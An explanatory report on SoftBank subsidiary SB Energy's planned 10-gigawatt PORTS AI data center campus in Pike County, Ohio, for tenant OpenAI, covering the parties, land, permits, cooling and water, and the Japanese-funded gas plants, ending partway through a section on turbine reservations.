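# SoftBank's role in the 10-gigawatt PORTS Technology Campus in Ohio

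## What was announced in March 2026, and who are the parties?

The PORTS Technology Campus is a planned group of AI data centers near the village of Piketon in Pike County, southern Ohio. Its developer is SB Energy, a US subsidiary of SoftBank Group, the Japanese investment company that Masayoshi Son runs. At full size, the campus could draw 10 gigawatts (GW) of electricity. That is about as much as 7.5 million homes need, based on the estimate of roughly 750,000 homes per gigawatt in Bloomberg's *SoftBank Planning Giant Ohio AI Data Center Powered by Gas* (2026). Since August 2026, the companies have called it the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus. Construction of the data centers had not started when SB Energy filed to sell shares to the public that September, according to the energy news outlet Latitude Media (2026).

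### The former enrichment plant

In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear program, chose the site for its power and water, according to *Route 23, Ohio* by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), a financial newsletter. The government built the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant there and used it to enrich uranium during the Cold War. Gaseous diffusion takes enormous amounts of power because it pumps uranium gas through a long chain of porous barriers to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. The Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative (2019), a local development body, counted five 345-kilovolt lines into the plant's main substation, with a combined design capacity of 4,860 megawatts, a little under half of what the campus would draw. The plant has since closed, and the Department of Energy, which owns the land, is cleaning it up under a contract with Southern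 Ohio Cleanup Company. Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank's 10 GW Ohio Campus Marks a Turning Point for AI Infrastructure* cites a Reuters report that the cleanup has already cost billions of dollars. In 2025 the department put Portsmouth on a list of 16 federal sites where it could invite technology companies to build, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*.

### The announcement of 20 March

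On Friday, 20 March 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick broke ground at the site with representatives of SoftBank, SB Energy and the utility AEP Ohio. The same day, the U.S. Department of Energy published *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), which contains most of the figures repeated in later coverage. SB Energy was "planning to build" 10 GW of new power generation, including 9.2 GW from natural gas, to supply a new 10 GW data center development. Japan would fund the gas plants with $33.3 billion under a trade agreement with the United States. SB Energy would pay another $4.2 billion for new and upgraded transmission lines in southern Ohio.

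The US government had already announced the gas project and its Japanese funding on 17 February. The March announcement added the data center, the federal land and the deal with the utility. The department did not identify the source of the remaining 0.8 GW of generation in its release or the accompanying fact sheet.

The U.S. Department of Energy's fact sheet, *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio* (2026), is the better guide to how far along each part was, because it uses different tenses for them. The department "is leasing" land to an SB Energy affiliate. SB Energy "has committed" to pay for the transmission work and faster cleanup of the old plant, and to put $40 million into a community benefits agreement. SB Energy and AEP "will agree" to a special electricity rate for the data center, so they had not yet made that agreement in March. The lease is the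 best documented part. Baxtel's *SB Energy* profile, an entry in a data center directory, dates the department's approval to November 2025 and the 189-acre lease to February 2026.

Son gave much larger numbers at the ceremony. He said the initial investment, including outside money, would reach $500 billion and the total would eventually reach $1.5 trillion, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank's Son Unveils AI Data Center Project in Ohio* (2026). Neither figure appears in the department's release or fact sheet, which give no price for the data center. Son's figures are best read as his ambition for the site, while the $33.3 billion and the $4.2 billion are for defined pieces of work.

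Nobody named a tenant either. The department wrote only that the campus "could" support research in fusion, quantum computing and national security. For five months, the public plan was for the world's largest AI data center, with no stated customer. On 17 August, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, emerged as the tenant for all of it. OpenAI had already bought into the developer, SB Energy, in January and formed a "preferred partnership" with it and SoftBank to build data centers.

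### What each party brings

**SoftBank Group** is the parent company and the project's link to Japan. On 21 March it launched the Portsmouth Consortium, a group of 12 Japanese and nine American companies that includes SoftBank, and became its secretariat. Other members include Hitachi, Toshiba, the turbine maker GE Vernova, the pipeline company Kinder Morgan and several large banks. According to SoftBank Group's *Launch of the "Portsmouth Consortium"* (2026), the members have "expressed their intention to participate", a much weaker commitment than an order or a loan.

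**SB Energy** is the developer. It will build, own and operate the data center, and it made most of the promises announced in March. The Department of Energy said then that SB Energy would also build the gas plants. But in its September share-sale filing, quoted by Latitude Media, SB Energy wrote that "we do not expect to own or operate" the plants, and that a SoftBank affiliate outside SB Energy's group is developing them. So "SoftBank is building the campus" can refer to the parent, SB Energy or this affiliate, and a commitment by one of them does not bind the others.

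**AEP Ohio** is the local arm of American Electric Power, one of the largest US utilities. It will build the high-voltage lines and substations that connect the campus to the grid, and SB Energy will pay for them. American Electric Power's chief executive, Bill Fehrman, said in March that the investment would not have been possible without the partnership.

**The Department of Energy** has leased out the 189 acres where the first phase is to be built, and in return SB Energy has promised to help fund the department's cleanup, according to the department's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). The campus is only partly on federal land, though news reports often describe it as a project on federal land. SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center* notice, a request for federal help with permits, places the data center complex on about 2,700 acres of adjacent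 private land. It also states that SB Energy does not anticipate federal financing for the complex.

**The Department of Commerce** handles the trade agreement under which Japan has pledged to invest $550 billion in the United States. It selected the gas plants to receive part of that money and has no other stated role in the data center.

### SB Energy and its owner

Son started SB Energy to deploy renewable power "at the scale required to combat climate change", according to *SB Energy, Inc*, an undated profile on the website of SEIA, the US solar industry's trade association. The company, based in Redwood City, California, says it was founded in 2019. For six years its business was solar farms and batteries.

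SB Energy began moving into data centers in 2025. In June, The Real Deal (2025), a property news outlet, reported that the company planned a campus costing about $3 billion on 595 acres in Milam County, Texas, next to its Orion Solar Belt solar farm. SB Energy planned to construct the buildings before finding an operator to lease them. County officials declined to discuss a tax break until it had signed a tenant. SB Energy also bought Studio 151, a firm that manages data center construction and had worked on 20 campuses. In January 2026, OpenAI signed a lease for 1.2 GW at the Texas site. SoftBank and OpenAI each invested $500 million in SB Energy at the same time, as SB Energy (2026) announced. Ares, a US investment manager, had already invested $800 million in 2025 for preferred shares, which rank ahead of ordinary stock for payouts.

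SoftBank still controls SB Energy despite the new investors. SoftBank Group's *SB Energy Announces Public Filing of Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a subsidiary. SoftBank will also remain the controlling shareholder after SB Energy lists on the stock market, able to outvote everyone else, according to an account of the prospectus in Adnkronos' *SoftBank-Linked SB Energy Files for U.S. IPO* (2026). SoftBank did not disclose its percentage stake in the September statement. OpenAI is both a part-owner of SB Energy and its largest customer. NVIDIA, whose processors will fill the Ohio buildings, became an investor in August with $1.5 billion.

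In the permit notice, SB Energy claims a "proven execution track record" in building and operating data centers and power plants at gigawatt scale. The claim is fair for power plants, since the company had about 2.2 GW of solar and battery projects running in California and Texas as of June 2026. But in its share-sale filing, which carries legal liability for misstatements, the company states, "No data center capacity is currently in operation." Two data center projects were under construction. Studio 151's staff bring experience from elsewhere, but SB Energy itself has yet to open a data center, and it had 223 employees when it filed, according to Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy* profile. The Ohio campus makes up 8.0 of the 8.8 GW of computing capacity in its portfolio, so its future as a data center business depends almost entirely on this site.

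### Gigawatts and GW-IT

Published accounts give the size of the campus as either 10 GW or 8 GW. Both figures are correct because they measure power at different points.

Electricity reaches the campus at the meter. Transformers and power supplies lose some of it as heat on the way to the machines. Fans, pumps and chillers use more to keep the machines cool. Only the rest runs the computers, and the industry counts that remainder separately as GW-IT ("IT" for information technology; SB Energy writes "IT-GW"). In its August release with NVIDIA, SB Energy (2026) gave the conversion for Ohio: at least 10 GW of generation "results in 8 IT-GW" of computing. The signed leases are more exact. They cover 8,024 megawatts, by Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the filing, against about 10 GW at the meter:

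8,024 MW ÷ 10,000 MW ≈ 0.80

About 80% of the power reaches the computers, and the rest goes to cooling and losses. Engineers usually express this as power usage effectiveness, which is total power divided by computing power, or about 1.25 here. The ratio is approximate because the 10 GW figure is a round planning number.

Lease sizes are given in GW-IT, while power plants and transmission lines are measured in ordinary gigawatts, so the figures can't be compared directly. The 9.2 GW of gas plants would fall 0.8 GW short of the 10 GW that the campus would draw at the meter, even though they seem more than enough for 8 GW-IT of computers. In March, SB Energy promised to make excess generation available to the grid. With 10 GW of plants and a 10 GW load, there is no excess on paper, so any surplus would have to come from hours when the computers run below their maximum, or from years when plant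 construction is ahead of the buildings.

Some statements do not specify whether a figure in megawatts means power at the meter or power that reaches the computers. OpenAI (2026), for example, expects "the first 800 megawatts" in 2028. If that is power at the meter, the computers would get about 640 megawatts.

### Timeline, February to December 2026

- **February:** An SB Energy subsidiary leases 189 acres of the Portsmouth site, according to Baxtel.
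- **17 February:** The US government announces the 9.2 GW gas project.
- **20 March:** The Departments of Energy and Commerce announce the campus and hold the groundbreaking.
- **21 March:** SoftBank Group launches the Portsmouth Consortium.
- **20 May:** SB Energy announces plans to file confidentially for a share offering, as reported in Bloomberg's *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026).
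- **27 May:** SB Energy applies to the US Army Corps of Engineers for a permit to build on the private land.
- **16 June:** The federal Permitting Council (2026) admits the campus to FAST-41, its program for coordinating permits.
- **17 August:** SB Energy, OpenAI and NVIDIA announce a 20-year lease and NVIDIA's financial backing.
- **1 September:** SB Energy files publicly for its share offering.
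- **3 November:** Parties to the state case on AEP's 765-kilovolt line file a settlement, according to Cape Fear Advisors.
- **18 November:** Pike County's commissioners approve a non-binding term sheet with SB Energy, as Salley (2026) reports in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*.
- **19 November:** SB Energy amends its share-offering filing.
- **5 December:** Due date for the state siting board's staff report on a 1.77 GW gas plant at the site.
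- **10 December:** Scheduled date of the first hearing on that plant.

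## What will SB Energy build, where, and by when?

SB Energy plans to build up to 17 data center buildings in Pike County and to own and run them for OpenAI. In its share-sale filing, the company sorts them into a group of nine with 4,248 megawatts of computing capacity and a group of eight with 3,776 megawatts, as Salley reports in *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (2026). The average is the same in both groups:

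4,248 MW ÷ 9 = 3,776 MW ÷ 8 = 472 MW

The match suggests that SB Energy intends to repeat one design 17 times. Each building would draw about 590 megawatts, including cooling and losses. The company has two data center projects under construction, both in Texas: Milam County, with 753 megawatts of computing capacity, and Cosmos, in the Austin area, with 50, according to a summary of the filing by Quartr, a financial data service. Two of the Ohio buildings would have more computing capacity than both Texas projects combined.

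Pike County's (2026) November term sheet refers to "up to seventeen" buildings and provides for lower payments to local bodies if SB Energy builds fewer.

SB Energy would deliver the buildings in four phases from 2028 to 2032, according to the data center directory Baxtel. OpenAI expects 800 megawatts in 2028, which is more than one building can use but less than two can, whether the figure counts all the power the buildings draw or only the power that reaches the computers. The first phase is therefore probably two buildings, with the second only partly in use at first.

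The construction phases depend on when power becomes available. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts to run largely on AEP's existing equipment, which has spare capacity partly because the enrichment plant closed. All capacity beyond that needs new power plants and transmission lines.

The later phases would also require much faster construction. If SB Energy finishes at most 0.8 GW-IT in 2028, it would have about 7.2 GW-IT left to finish by the end of 2032, or 1.8 GW-IT a year for four years. Each year's total would be more than twice the capacity of its entire current construction program. OpenAI makes the schedule conditional on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing, so 2032 is a target, not a guaranteed date.

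### What the developer supplies and what the tenant brings

Data center developers often describe their work as "land, power and shell": they acquire a site, secure its electricity supply and put up a building without computers inside. The tenant then fits it out. In Ohio, SB Energy will also install the cooling system and the equipment that distributes power inside each building, so that OpenAI receives halls ready for use.

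SB Energy's responsibility ends at the racks, the metal cabinets that hold the servers, but sources differ on who supplies them. According to Quartr's summary, SB Energy provides the infrastructure "through the rack" and its customers bring the servers and chips. Baxtel describes the buildings as ready for racks, which would mean OpenAI supplies the cabinets. In both accounts, OpenAI is responsible for the processors, which cost far more than the racks.

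OpenAI has agreed to fill the campus exclusively with NVIDIA systems. The two companies are working together on design, testing and commissioning because the power and cooling have to suit those systems. After the handover, SB Energy will keep operating the buildings throughout the 20-year leases, and OpenAI will use the computers.

Any price for the campus that includes the computers covers far more than SB Energy has agreed to build.

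### Federal land or private land?

Most of the campus will stand on private land, although federal officials presented it in March as a reuse of the enrichment plant. The Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (April 2026) placed the data center "on leased land" at the federal site. After the share-sale filing came out in September, Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* still described the campus as being on federal land.

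The federal notice about SB Energy's permit request places the complex on about 2,700 private acres. SB Energy asked for help with a single permit, for work on that land, and requested no permitting support from the Department of Energy. The notice does not indicate that any data center was planned on federal land, but since the request covered only the private property, this does not show that SB Energy had dropped the federal site.

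On 28 May, SB Energy applied to the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency (Ohio EPA) for permission to disturb streams and wetlands. Its *Application for Section 401 Water Quality Certification* (2026) places the "10 GW data center complex" on about 1,016 private acres, with an address on Bobo Road. Forster (2026), in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*, found from the maps that the parcels are mostly farmland north and east of the old plant. SB Energy did not own the land at that point but held options, which are rights to buy it later at agreed terms.

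After two announcements placed a 10 GW complex on different land, Forster, a reporter for the public broadcaster WOUB, asked whether SB Energy meant to build two. A spokesperson said there would be one, with 10 GW in total across both properties, and that the company had not decided how to divide it between them. By September, SB Energy had told investors in the share-sale filing that it expected to build a substantial majority of the buildings on land the Department of Energy does not own, according to Salley.

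The part of the campus on federal land may be a single building. Baxtel describes the 189 leased acres as the site of the first building, which would hold about 6% of the campus's computing capacity. This seems to conflict with the U.S. Department of Energy's statement in March that the "initial phase" would go on those acres, because that phase is 800 megawatts and one building cannot hold that much. Either a second building will go on the leased acres, or part of the first phase will go on private land.

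The planned private footprint has since shrunk. *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026) reported that by November, SB Energy had cut the area in its Ohio EPA application from more than 1,000 acres to less than 500. The records that Salley reviewed in October include six large data center buildings near Bobo Road. At 472 megawatts each, they would hold about 2.8 GW-IT, roughly a third of the campus. SB Energy told Forster that it still planned 10 GW across "multiple standalone projects", not all of which were in this application, so further applications are likely before it can build out the whole site. In mid-November, it was unclear how much of the campus the remaining acres would hold.

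### The federal lease and the cleanup

The 189 acres are about 5% of the federal site, which covers 3,777 acres according to Ohio University's *PORTSfuture groundwork continues to pay off with job growth* (2026). The Department of Energy has announced the lease without giving its rent or length, so outsiders cannot judge whether SB Energy is paying a market price.

Public statements about SB Energy's promise to contribute to the cleanup are just as vague. The department wrote in March that the company had committed to "helping fund" faster work. Ally Copple, SoftBank's head of communications, told The Post, Ohio University's student newspaper, that SB Energy "has committed to paying for accelerated cleanup and remediation at the site". The department's wording implies that SB Energy will pay a share of the cost, while Copple's could mean that it will pay all of the extra cost. Neither statement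 includes an amount or a deadline. The whole cleanup runs to billions of dollars, so the company's contribution could be anything from a token payment to a major one.

SB Energy has its own reason to want the cleanup done sooner, because the department can release land for building only after making it safe. The department expects the cleanup to continue into the next decade. WOUB tried to find out how much of the site was ready for data centers but could not. Any building that SB Energy hopes to add on the federal side before 2032 depends partly on how much land is ready.

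Residents have a different interest in the cleanup. One person interviewed by The Post described chemicals and radioactive particles entering Little Beaver Creek, which drains through Big Beaver Creek into the Scioto River. In its Ohio EPA application, SB Energy lists the same creeks among the watersheds where it plans to build.

### The permits, one by one

The data center buildings need several approvals, mostly because the land has streams, wetlands and possibly protected bats. The gas plants go through a separate state process.

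Under the Clean Water Act, a developer needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill federally protected streams or wetlands. Small projects can use a standing general permit. SB Energy expected to need an individual permit, which involves public notice and an environmental review of the specific project.

The Permitting Council's *Permitting Action Modification History* does not name the project, but its timetable matches the campus's filing date. SB Energy applied on 27 May 2026 and completed the application on 10 July, and the Corps published its notice on 13 July. The Corps planned to issue a provisional notification, an interim answer given while other approvals are outstanding, by 1 October. It moved that date to 30 October because SB Energy had not supplied technical information the Corps needed. The target for a final decision stayed at 23 December.

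In late September, the Permitting Council reported that the permit would be further delayed because SB Energy had substantially redrawn its site boundary to avoid a cultural site, according to Forster. The council said the change had greatly reduced the effect on sensitive cultural resources. It did not identify the site, and the Corps did not answer Forster's questions. SB Energy told him it had dropped the parcels for several reasons, including "contiguity with the rest of the development". The two accounts are compatible, but only the council's explains why the permit was late. As of mid-November, SB Energy was still working only where it would not disturb waterways. A decision by 23 December is possible but looks doubtful.

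**Endangered bats.** Before the Corps can issue its permit, it must consult the US Fish and Wildlife Service on threatened and endangered species. The concern is the northern long-eared bat, which roosts in trees in summer, and other bat species that may live on the site. SB Energy must prepare a biological assessment describing the likely harm, and the service responds with a biological opinion. When it filed its federal notice, the company said this consultation was under way. The service's undated entry in the Permitting Council's *FAST-41 Postings by Agencies for PORTS Technology Campus* contained no findings or documents. The Corps' entry also contained none, and directed anyone who wanted the application to contact its Huntington office.

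**Ohio EPA.** The Corps cannot issue its permit until Ohio either certifies under Section 401 of the Clean Water Act that the work will meet state water standards or waives that certification. An Ohio EPA (2024) rule gives developers up to 45 days after the Corps's public notice to apply, but SB Energy applied more than six weeks before the notice.

Ohio also has its own permit for isolated wetlands, which have no surface connection to larger waters. The Supreme Court narrowed the Clean Water Act in *Sackett v. EPA* in 2023, so federal law no longer protects most of these wetlands.

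SB Energy's May application contained two possible layouts. One had clusters of smaller buildings and would avoid every stream and wetland. The other had fewer clusters of much larger buildings and would do the most damage. SB Energy preferred neither and told Forster that it would work out a final layout during the permit process, so the public had two extremes to comment on but no actual plan.

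The later version specified that the work would affect 14 streams and 18 wetlands in the Lower Scioto River watershed (Salley, *Ohio EPA to take public comment Nov. 4 on PORTS wetland permits*, 2026). The applicant, now a company called Portsmouth DevCo, sought both the Section 401 certification and an isolated wetland permit. Ohio EPA held a public meeting at the YMCA in Waverly on 4 November (Buckeye Country 105.5, *Public Meeting(s) on Part of Massive Data Center Planned for Pike County*, 2026). The agency was to decide after written comments closed on 12 November.

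SB Energy has one state approval. By late October, Ohio EPA had authorized it to discharge stormwater from a construction site, according to Salley. This type of authorization covers muddy runoff from bare ground and allows earthwork to start where the company does not touch a stream or wetland.

**FAST-41** is a federal program that gives large projects a joint timetable for all their federal reviews. The agencies publish and update the timetable on a public dashboard. To qualify, SB Energy had to show that the campus would cost more than $200 million, needed a federal environmental review and could not use a shortened one. The campus was the first in the program's category for advanced computing, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026), and the Corps leads the federal reviews. FAST-41 makes delays visible, as it did with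 the missing technical information and the cultural site. It does not grant permits or change the legal tests that the Corps and the Fish and Wildlife Service apply.

### Cooling and water

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. At full size, the campus would have to remove about 8 GW of heat continuously.

SB Energy plans to use closed-loop, air-cooled systems. In a typical design, a liquid absorbs heat from the processors and flows to a cooling distribution unit. *Data Center Cooling System*, a guide by the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government energy laboratory, explains that the unit passes the heat to a second loop serving the whole building and keeps the liquid near the computers at the right temperature, pressure and chemistry. Banks of fans and coils remove heat from the air around equipment that has no liquid cooling. The building's loop then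 carries the heat outdoors, where fans blow air across the pipes to cool the water before it recirculates.

Many data centers use cooling towers for the last step. A tower removes heat efficiently by letting some of the water evaporate, but the operator has to keep replacing that water. A closed loop loses very little water, but its fans and chillers use more electricity, especially in hot weather. This is part of the reason the campus needs about 10 GW to run 8 GW of computers.

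OpenAI expects that once the system is full, the data center will use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people, mainly for restrooms, cleaning and landscaping. This is plausible for a closed loop, and with 2,500 permanent workers it would be a modest amount for a site this large. OpenAI also promises that the data center will use far less water than the enrichment plant did, but the plant used so much that this should be easy to achieve.

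Neither promise specifies a number of gallons. OpenAI says it will publish the expected use once the site design is final, then report actual use every year. The first fill could be large, because SB Energy warns investors that the systems need "significant initial volumes of water", according to Cape Fear Advisors. The company also describes its systems as "primarily" closed-loop and air-cooled, so some parts may use other methods. The comparison with an office building covers only the data center, and the gas plants may need water too.

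SB Energy and OpenAI are working with the Department of Energy to use the water system already on the federal site. OpenAI has also promised to pay for new water infrastructure together with local communities. The leases set deadlines for the water connection, so it also affects the schedule.

### How far construction has got

The groundbreaking in March was ceremonial, and SB Energy left the construction dates blank when it applied to Ohio EPA two months later. In its September filing, the company still listed the campus among the projects that "remain under development", in a passage quoted by Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026). The company also reported having every material construction permit for Cosmos, the small Texas project, but the Ohio campus still needed approval from the Corps and Ohio EPA.

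In October, SB Energy announced that it would start clearing and leveling land for the first phase within weeks, according to Baxtel. Cape Fear Advisors reported that satellite images from 27 October to 10 November showed cleared land near the sites of the first two buildings but no foundations. The company had therefore begun preparing the site roughly on schedule.

On 17 November, Forster reported that grading was beginning on a limited area, under permits that SB Energy already held. The spokesperson expected construction of the first 800-megawatt phase to start before the end of the year and capacity to come online in stages from 2028. The latest evidence before early December therefore indicates that SB Energy had cleared some land and started to level it, but had not begun work on the buildings. If that work starts by the end of 2026, the company will have about one to two years to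 bring the first computers online, depending on when in 2028 they are switched on.

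## Who will build, own and pay for the gas plants?

Under the current plan, Japan would pay the $33.3 billion for the gas plants, the US Department of Commerce and an arm of a Japanese state bank would own them together, and a SoftBank affiliate would run them. SoftBank would not pay for the plants, even though they are meant to power a SoftBank company's campus. Very little of the plan is firm. Japan's first loans cover less than 6% of the cost, and as of early December 2026 Ohio had not approved any of the plants.

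### The terms of Japan's $550 billion pledge

Japan made the pledge in July 2025 as part of a deal that lowered US tariffs on Japanese goods. The two governments set out the terms that September in a memorandum of understanding. The memorandum is not legally binding, but it gives Japan a strong reason to pay, because the United States can raise tariffs again if Japan declines to fund a project.

The US president chooses the projects from recommendations by a committee under the Commerce Secretary, which first consults another committee with members from the US and Japan. Japan then has at least 45 business days to provide the money. The president can choose projects until 19 January 2029, the day before Donald Trump's term ends.

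The US government, or someone it appoints, sets up and manages a separate company for each project. The United States and Japan share equally the cash left after the project's costs until each has received a set amount. After that, the United States takes 90% and Japan 10%. If the Ohio plants had $1 billion left after costs in a year, Japan would receive $500 million during the equal split and $100 million afterwards.

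SoftBank is not a party to the memorandum and gets no share of that cash under it, but it would benefit indirectly. SB Energy's campus would get its power without SB Energy or SoftBank having to raise $33.3 billion, and the SoftBank affiliate would presumably earn fees for running the plants.

The Ohio plants were among the first three projects Trump selected. The others are an oil export facility in Texas and a synthetic diamond factory in Georgia, according to Jiji Press' *JBIC, Commercial Banks to Lend 2.2 B. Dollars for U.S. Investment*. The three projects will cost $36 billion in total. The Ohio plants account for more than 90% of that and would use about 6% of the $550 billion pledge.

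### How much money has Japan provided?

The Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), a lender that the Japanese state owns, signed the first loan agreement on 17 April 2026. According to JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in United States* (2026), the bank is lending about $630 million to Japan Invest 3 LLC, a US company that it set up with its own equity. Private banks are lending to the same company, which brings the total to about $1,885 million. Measured against the cost of the project, that is:

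$1,885 million ÷ $33,300 million ≈ 5.7%

JBIC describes the loan as the "initial investment", and Jiji Press reported that more will follow as the three projects progress. Lenders commonly release money for large construction projects in stages, so a small first payment does not by itself indicate trouble. But the $33.3 billion in the March announcement is a planned total, and Japan did not pay out the full amount that spring or commit to all of it in a loan contract.

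Ohio also received less in proportion to its cost than the other two projects. The lenders agreed to provide about $2,221 million for all three, which leaves about $336 million for Texas and Georgia. Those two will cost roughly $2.7 billion, so their first loans cover about 12% of the cost, twice Ohio's share. The most likely reason is that the Ohio plants were at an early stage and had no final sites for the turbines when the US government announced them.

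Japan's taxpayers carry much of the risk. JBIC is providing a third of the money, and three of Japan's largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, were expected to provide the rest. Nippon Export and Investment Insurance (NEXI), a state-backed insurer, covers the private banks' loans, so it would have to compensate them if Japan Invest 3 could not repay. SoftBank has no stated role in the financing. It is not the borrower, and JBIC's announcement does not mention a SoftBank guarantee.

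Japan Invest 3 will use the loans to invest in the gas project and will not build anything itself. The money will pass from the lenders to Japan Invest 3, then to the company that owns the plants, and finally to builders and suppliers. SB Energy does not appear in that chain.

The $33.3 billion may have to pay for transmission as well as power plants, because JBIC describes the project as gas generation "and related transmission infrastructure". Neither JBIC nor the Department of Energy has published a breakdown, so it is unclear how any transmission portion relates to the $4.2 billion that SB Energy has promised for AEP's lines.

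### Who will own and run the plants?

SB Energy's role in the plants shrank during 2026. On 17 February, the Commerce Department announced the Portsmouth Powered Land Project, a $33 billion gas plant that SB Energy would operate, according to Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant*. By September, SB Energy no longer expected to operate it. According to Cape Fear Advisors' account of the share-sale filing, a SoftBank affiliate would operate the plants for a company that the Commerce Department and a JBIC entity own jointly.

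The September version fits the memorandum better than the February version does. The memorandum puts each investment in a company that the US government controls, so SB Energy could have built or run the plants for a fee but was unlikely to own them. Japan Invest 3 is most likely the JBIC entity, since JBIC set it up to invest in this project.

In its filing, SB Energy gave investors a much more cautious account of the funding than the public got in March. The company writes only that the plants are "expected to be funded" under the US-Japan partnership, and warns that the commitments are "subject to political and budgetary processes". It also states that "no binding or non-binding agreement has been executed" between SB Energy and any government body on the funding, construction, ownership or operation of the plants, which rules out even a letter of intent.

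This seems to conflict with SB Energy's own notice to the federal permitting program, in which the company stated that the Commerce Department had "awarded" funding to the gas plants. Both statements can be true, because Trump could choose the project and Japan could begin to fund it without a contract with SB Energy. The denial in the filing also covers only SB Energy's own agreements, so it would still be accurate if the SoftBank affiliate had signed something with the Commerce Department or Japan Invest 3, as it may have.

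Cape Fear Advisors noticed that when SB Energy amended the filing on 19 November, it changed a footnote describing the plants from "not yet financed, constructed or contracted" to "not yet financed or constructed". The deletion suggests that someone signed a contract for the plants during the autumn, perhaps for equipment or construction, but a lawyer may just have corrected a phrase that was too broad from the start. SB Energy still considered the plants unfinanced seven months after JBIC signed its loan, which makes sense if the loan covers only the first few percent of the cost.

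Under this arrangement, SB Energy will depend on plants it does not control, because most of the capacity it has leased to OpenAI cannot run without new generation. SB Energy will need a contract to buy the plants' output or a way to get the same power through the grid.

A low price in such a contract would help SB Energy and OpenAI but hurt Japan's lenders and leave less cash for the two governments to share. SoftBank would be on both sides of the contract, as the controlling owner of the buyer and the parent or affiliate of the plants' operator. It would benefit from cheap power for the campus, so the US and Japanese governments would have to make sure that the plants still earned enough to repay the loans.

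### The plants, one by one

The "9.2 GW gas plant" in official statements is several plants, which Portsmouth Gas DevCo, LLC is applying to build. Cape Fear Advisors found two of the company's plants in the records of the Ohio Power Siting Board, the state body that approves large power plants, and a third only in a filing with PJM, the regional grid operator.

| Size | Where it appears | Stage |
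|---|---|---|
| 1.77 GW | Ohio Power Siting Board | Staff report due 5 December 2026; hearings on 10 December and 6 January 2027 |
| 5 GW | Ohio Power Siting Board | Not yet a full application as of 16 November |
| About 3.5 GW | PJM filing only | No siting board case found by mid-November |

Only the smallest plant is close to a decision. The board's staff study an application and recommend whether to approve it and on what conditions. The board then normally holds a local hearing for residents to speak and a more formal one for the parties to present evidence and question witnesses, before its members vote. With a hearing set for 6 January, the board is very unlikely to approve the plant before 2027, and a developer cannot start building a plant of this size without approval. The Department of Energy said in March that it expected construction on "the project" to begin in 2026. Clearing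 the data center site may count, but construction of the gas plants almost certainly won't begin that year.

The 1.77 GW plant would produce almost exactly enough power for three data center buildings, which would each use about 590 megawatts. This may be a coincidence, but it would make sense for SB Energy and its affiliate to add power and buildings in matching steps. The plant and the 800 megawatts that OpenAI expects to draw largely through existing equipment would together support a little over a quarter of the campus. The rest depends on the two larger plants, which had barely entered the approval process in November. SB Energy is due to finish the last buildings in 2032.

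The sizes do not add up to the official figure:

1.77 GW + 5 GW + 3.5 GW ≈ 10.3 GW

That is about 1.1 GW more than the 9.2 GW in the trade agreement and in SB Energy's filing, and no two of the plants add up to 9.2 GW. The developer may have requested more capacity than it expects to build, to leave room for design changes, or part of one plant may fall outside the Japanese-funded program. SB Energy does not explain in its filing how Portsmouth Gas DevCo relates to that program, or whether Portsmouth Gas DevCo is the SoftBank affiliate that will operate the plants. Then​ame closely resembles that of Portsmouth DevCo, which applied for the campus's wetland permits, and this suggests that the two companies have the same parent.

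The plants will also need air permits from Ohio's Environmental Protection Agency before construction starts, as the Clean Air Act requires for large new gas plants. These permits limit pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and require up-to-date equipment to control them. When the developer filled in a form for JBIC, apparently in February, it had not prepared any environmental permit applications because it had not decided where the turbines would go. It listed air, water and endangered species permits as still to be obtained.

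### The pipeline

The most efficient type of gas plant, a combined-cycle plant, burns gas in a turbine and then uses the hot exhaust to make steam for another turbine. At full output, 9.2 GW of efficient combined-cycle plants would burn roughly 1.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day, about 1.5% of US gas consumption.

The developer plans a pipeline to bring gas to the site, but nobody had filed an application for it as of 12 November, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The pipeline could delay the plants even if the siting board approves them promptly. Lenders are also usually reluctant to finance a gas plant until its developer can show where the fuel will come from.

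Kinder Morgan, the pipeline company in SoftBank's Portsmouth Consortium, is a natural candidate to build the line, but its membership does not commit it to doing so.

### What is the other 0.8 GW?

In March, the U.S. Department of Energy did not explain the remaining 0.8 GW of planned generation, and the JBIC documents cover only the gas-fired portion.

Solar power and batteries are one possibility, because they are SB Energy's original business and, according to Quartr's summary of the November filing, the only kinds of generation and storage that the company owns and operates. But solar panels produce nothing at night and less in winter. In Ohio, 0.8 GW of panels would average less than 0.2 GW over a year, so they would be a poor match for computers that run around the clock.

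The figure also matches the size of the campus's first phase, 800 MW. The Department of Energy may have subtracted the 9.2 GW of gas from the campus's 10 GW and loosely described the remainder as new generation, when it was power from the grid. This would explain why no one has announced a plant of that size, but it is only a guess.

There may be no separate 0.8 GW plant. The three gas plants in the Ohio and PJM records would have enough combined capacity to supply the full 10 GW. But every plant stops for maintenance and repairs, so the campus would need spare generation or backup from the grid.

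### Turbine reservations

SoftBank's largest known spending on power for its US data centers has been to reserve equipment. Demand from data centers has exceeded the supply of large gas turbines, which only a few companies make. Buyers can pay to hold a place in a manufacturer's production schedule, often years before delivery, but they usually can't get all of that money back if they change their plans.

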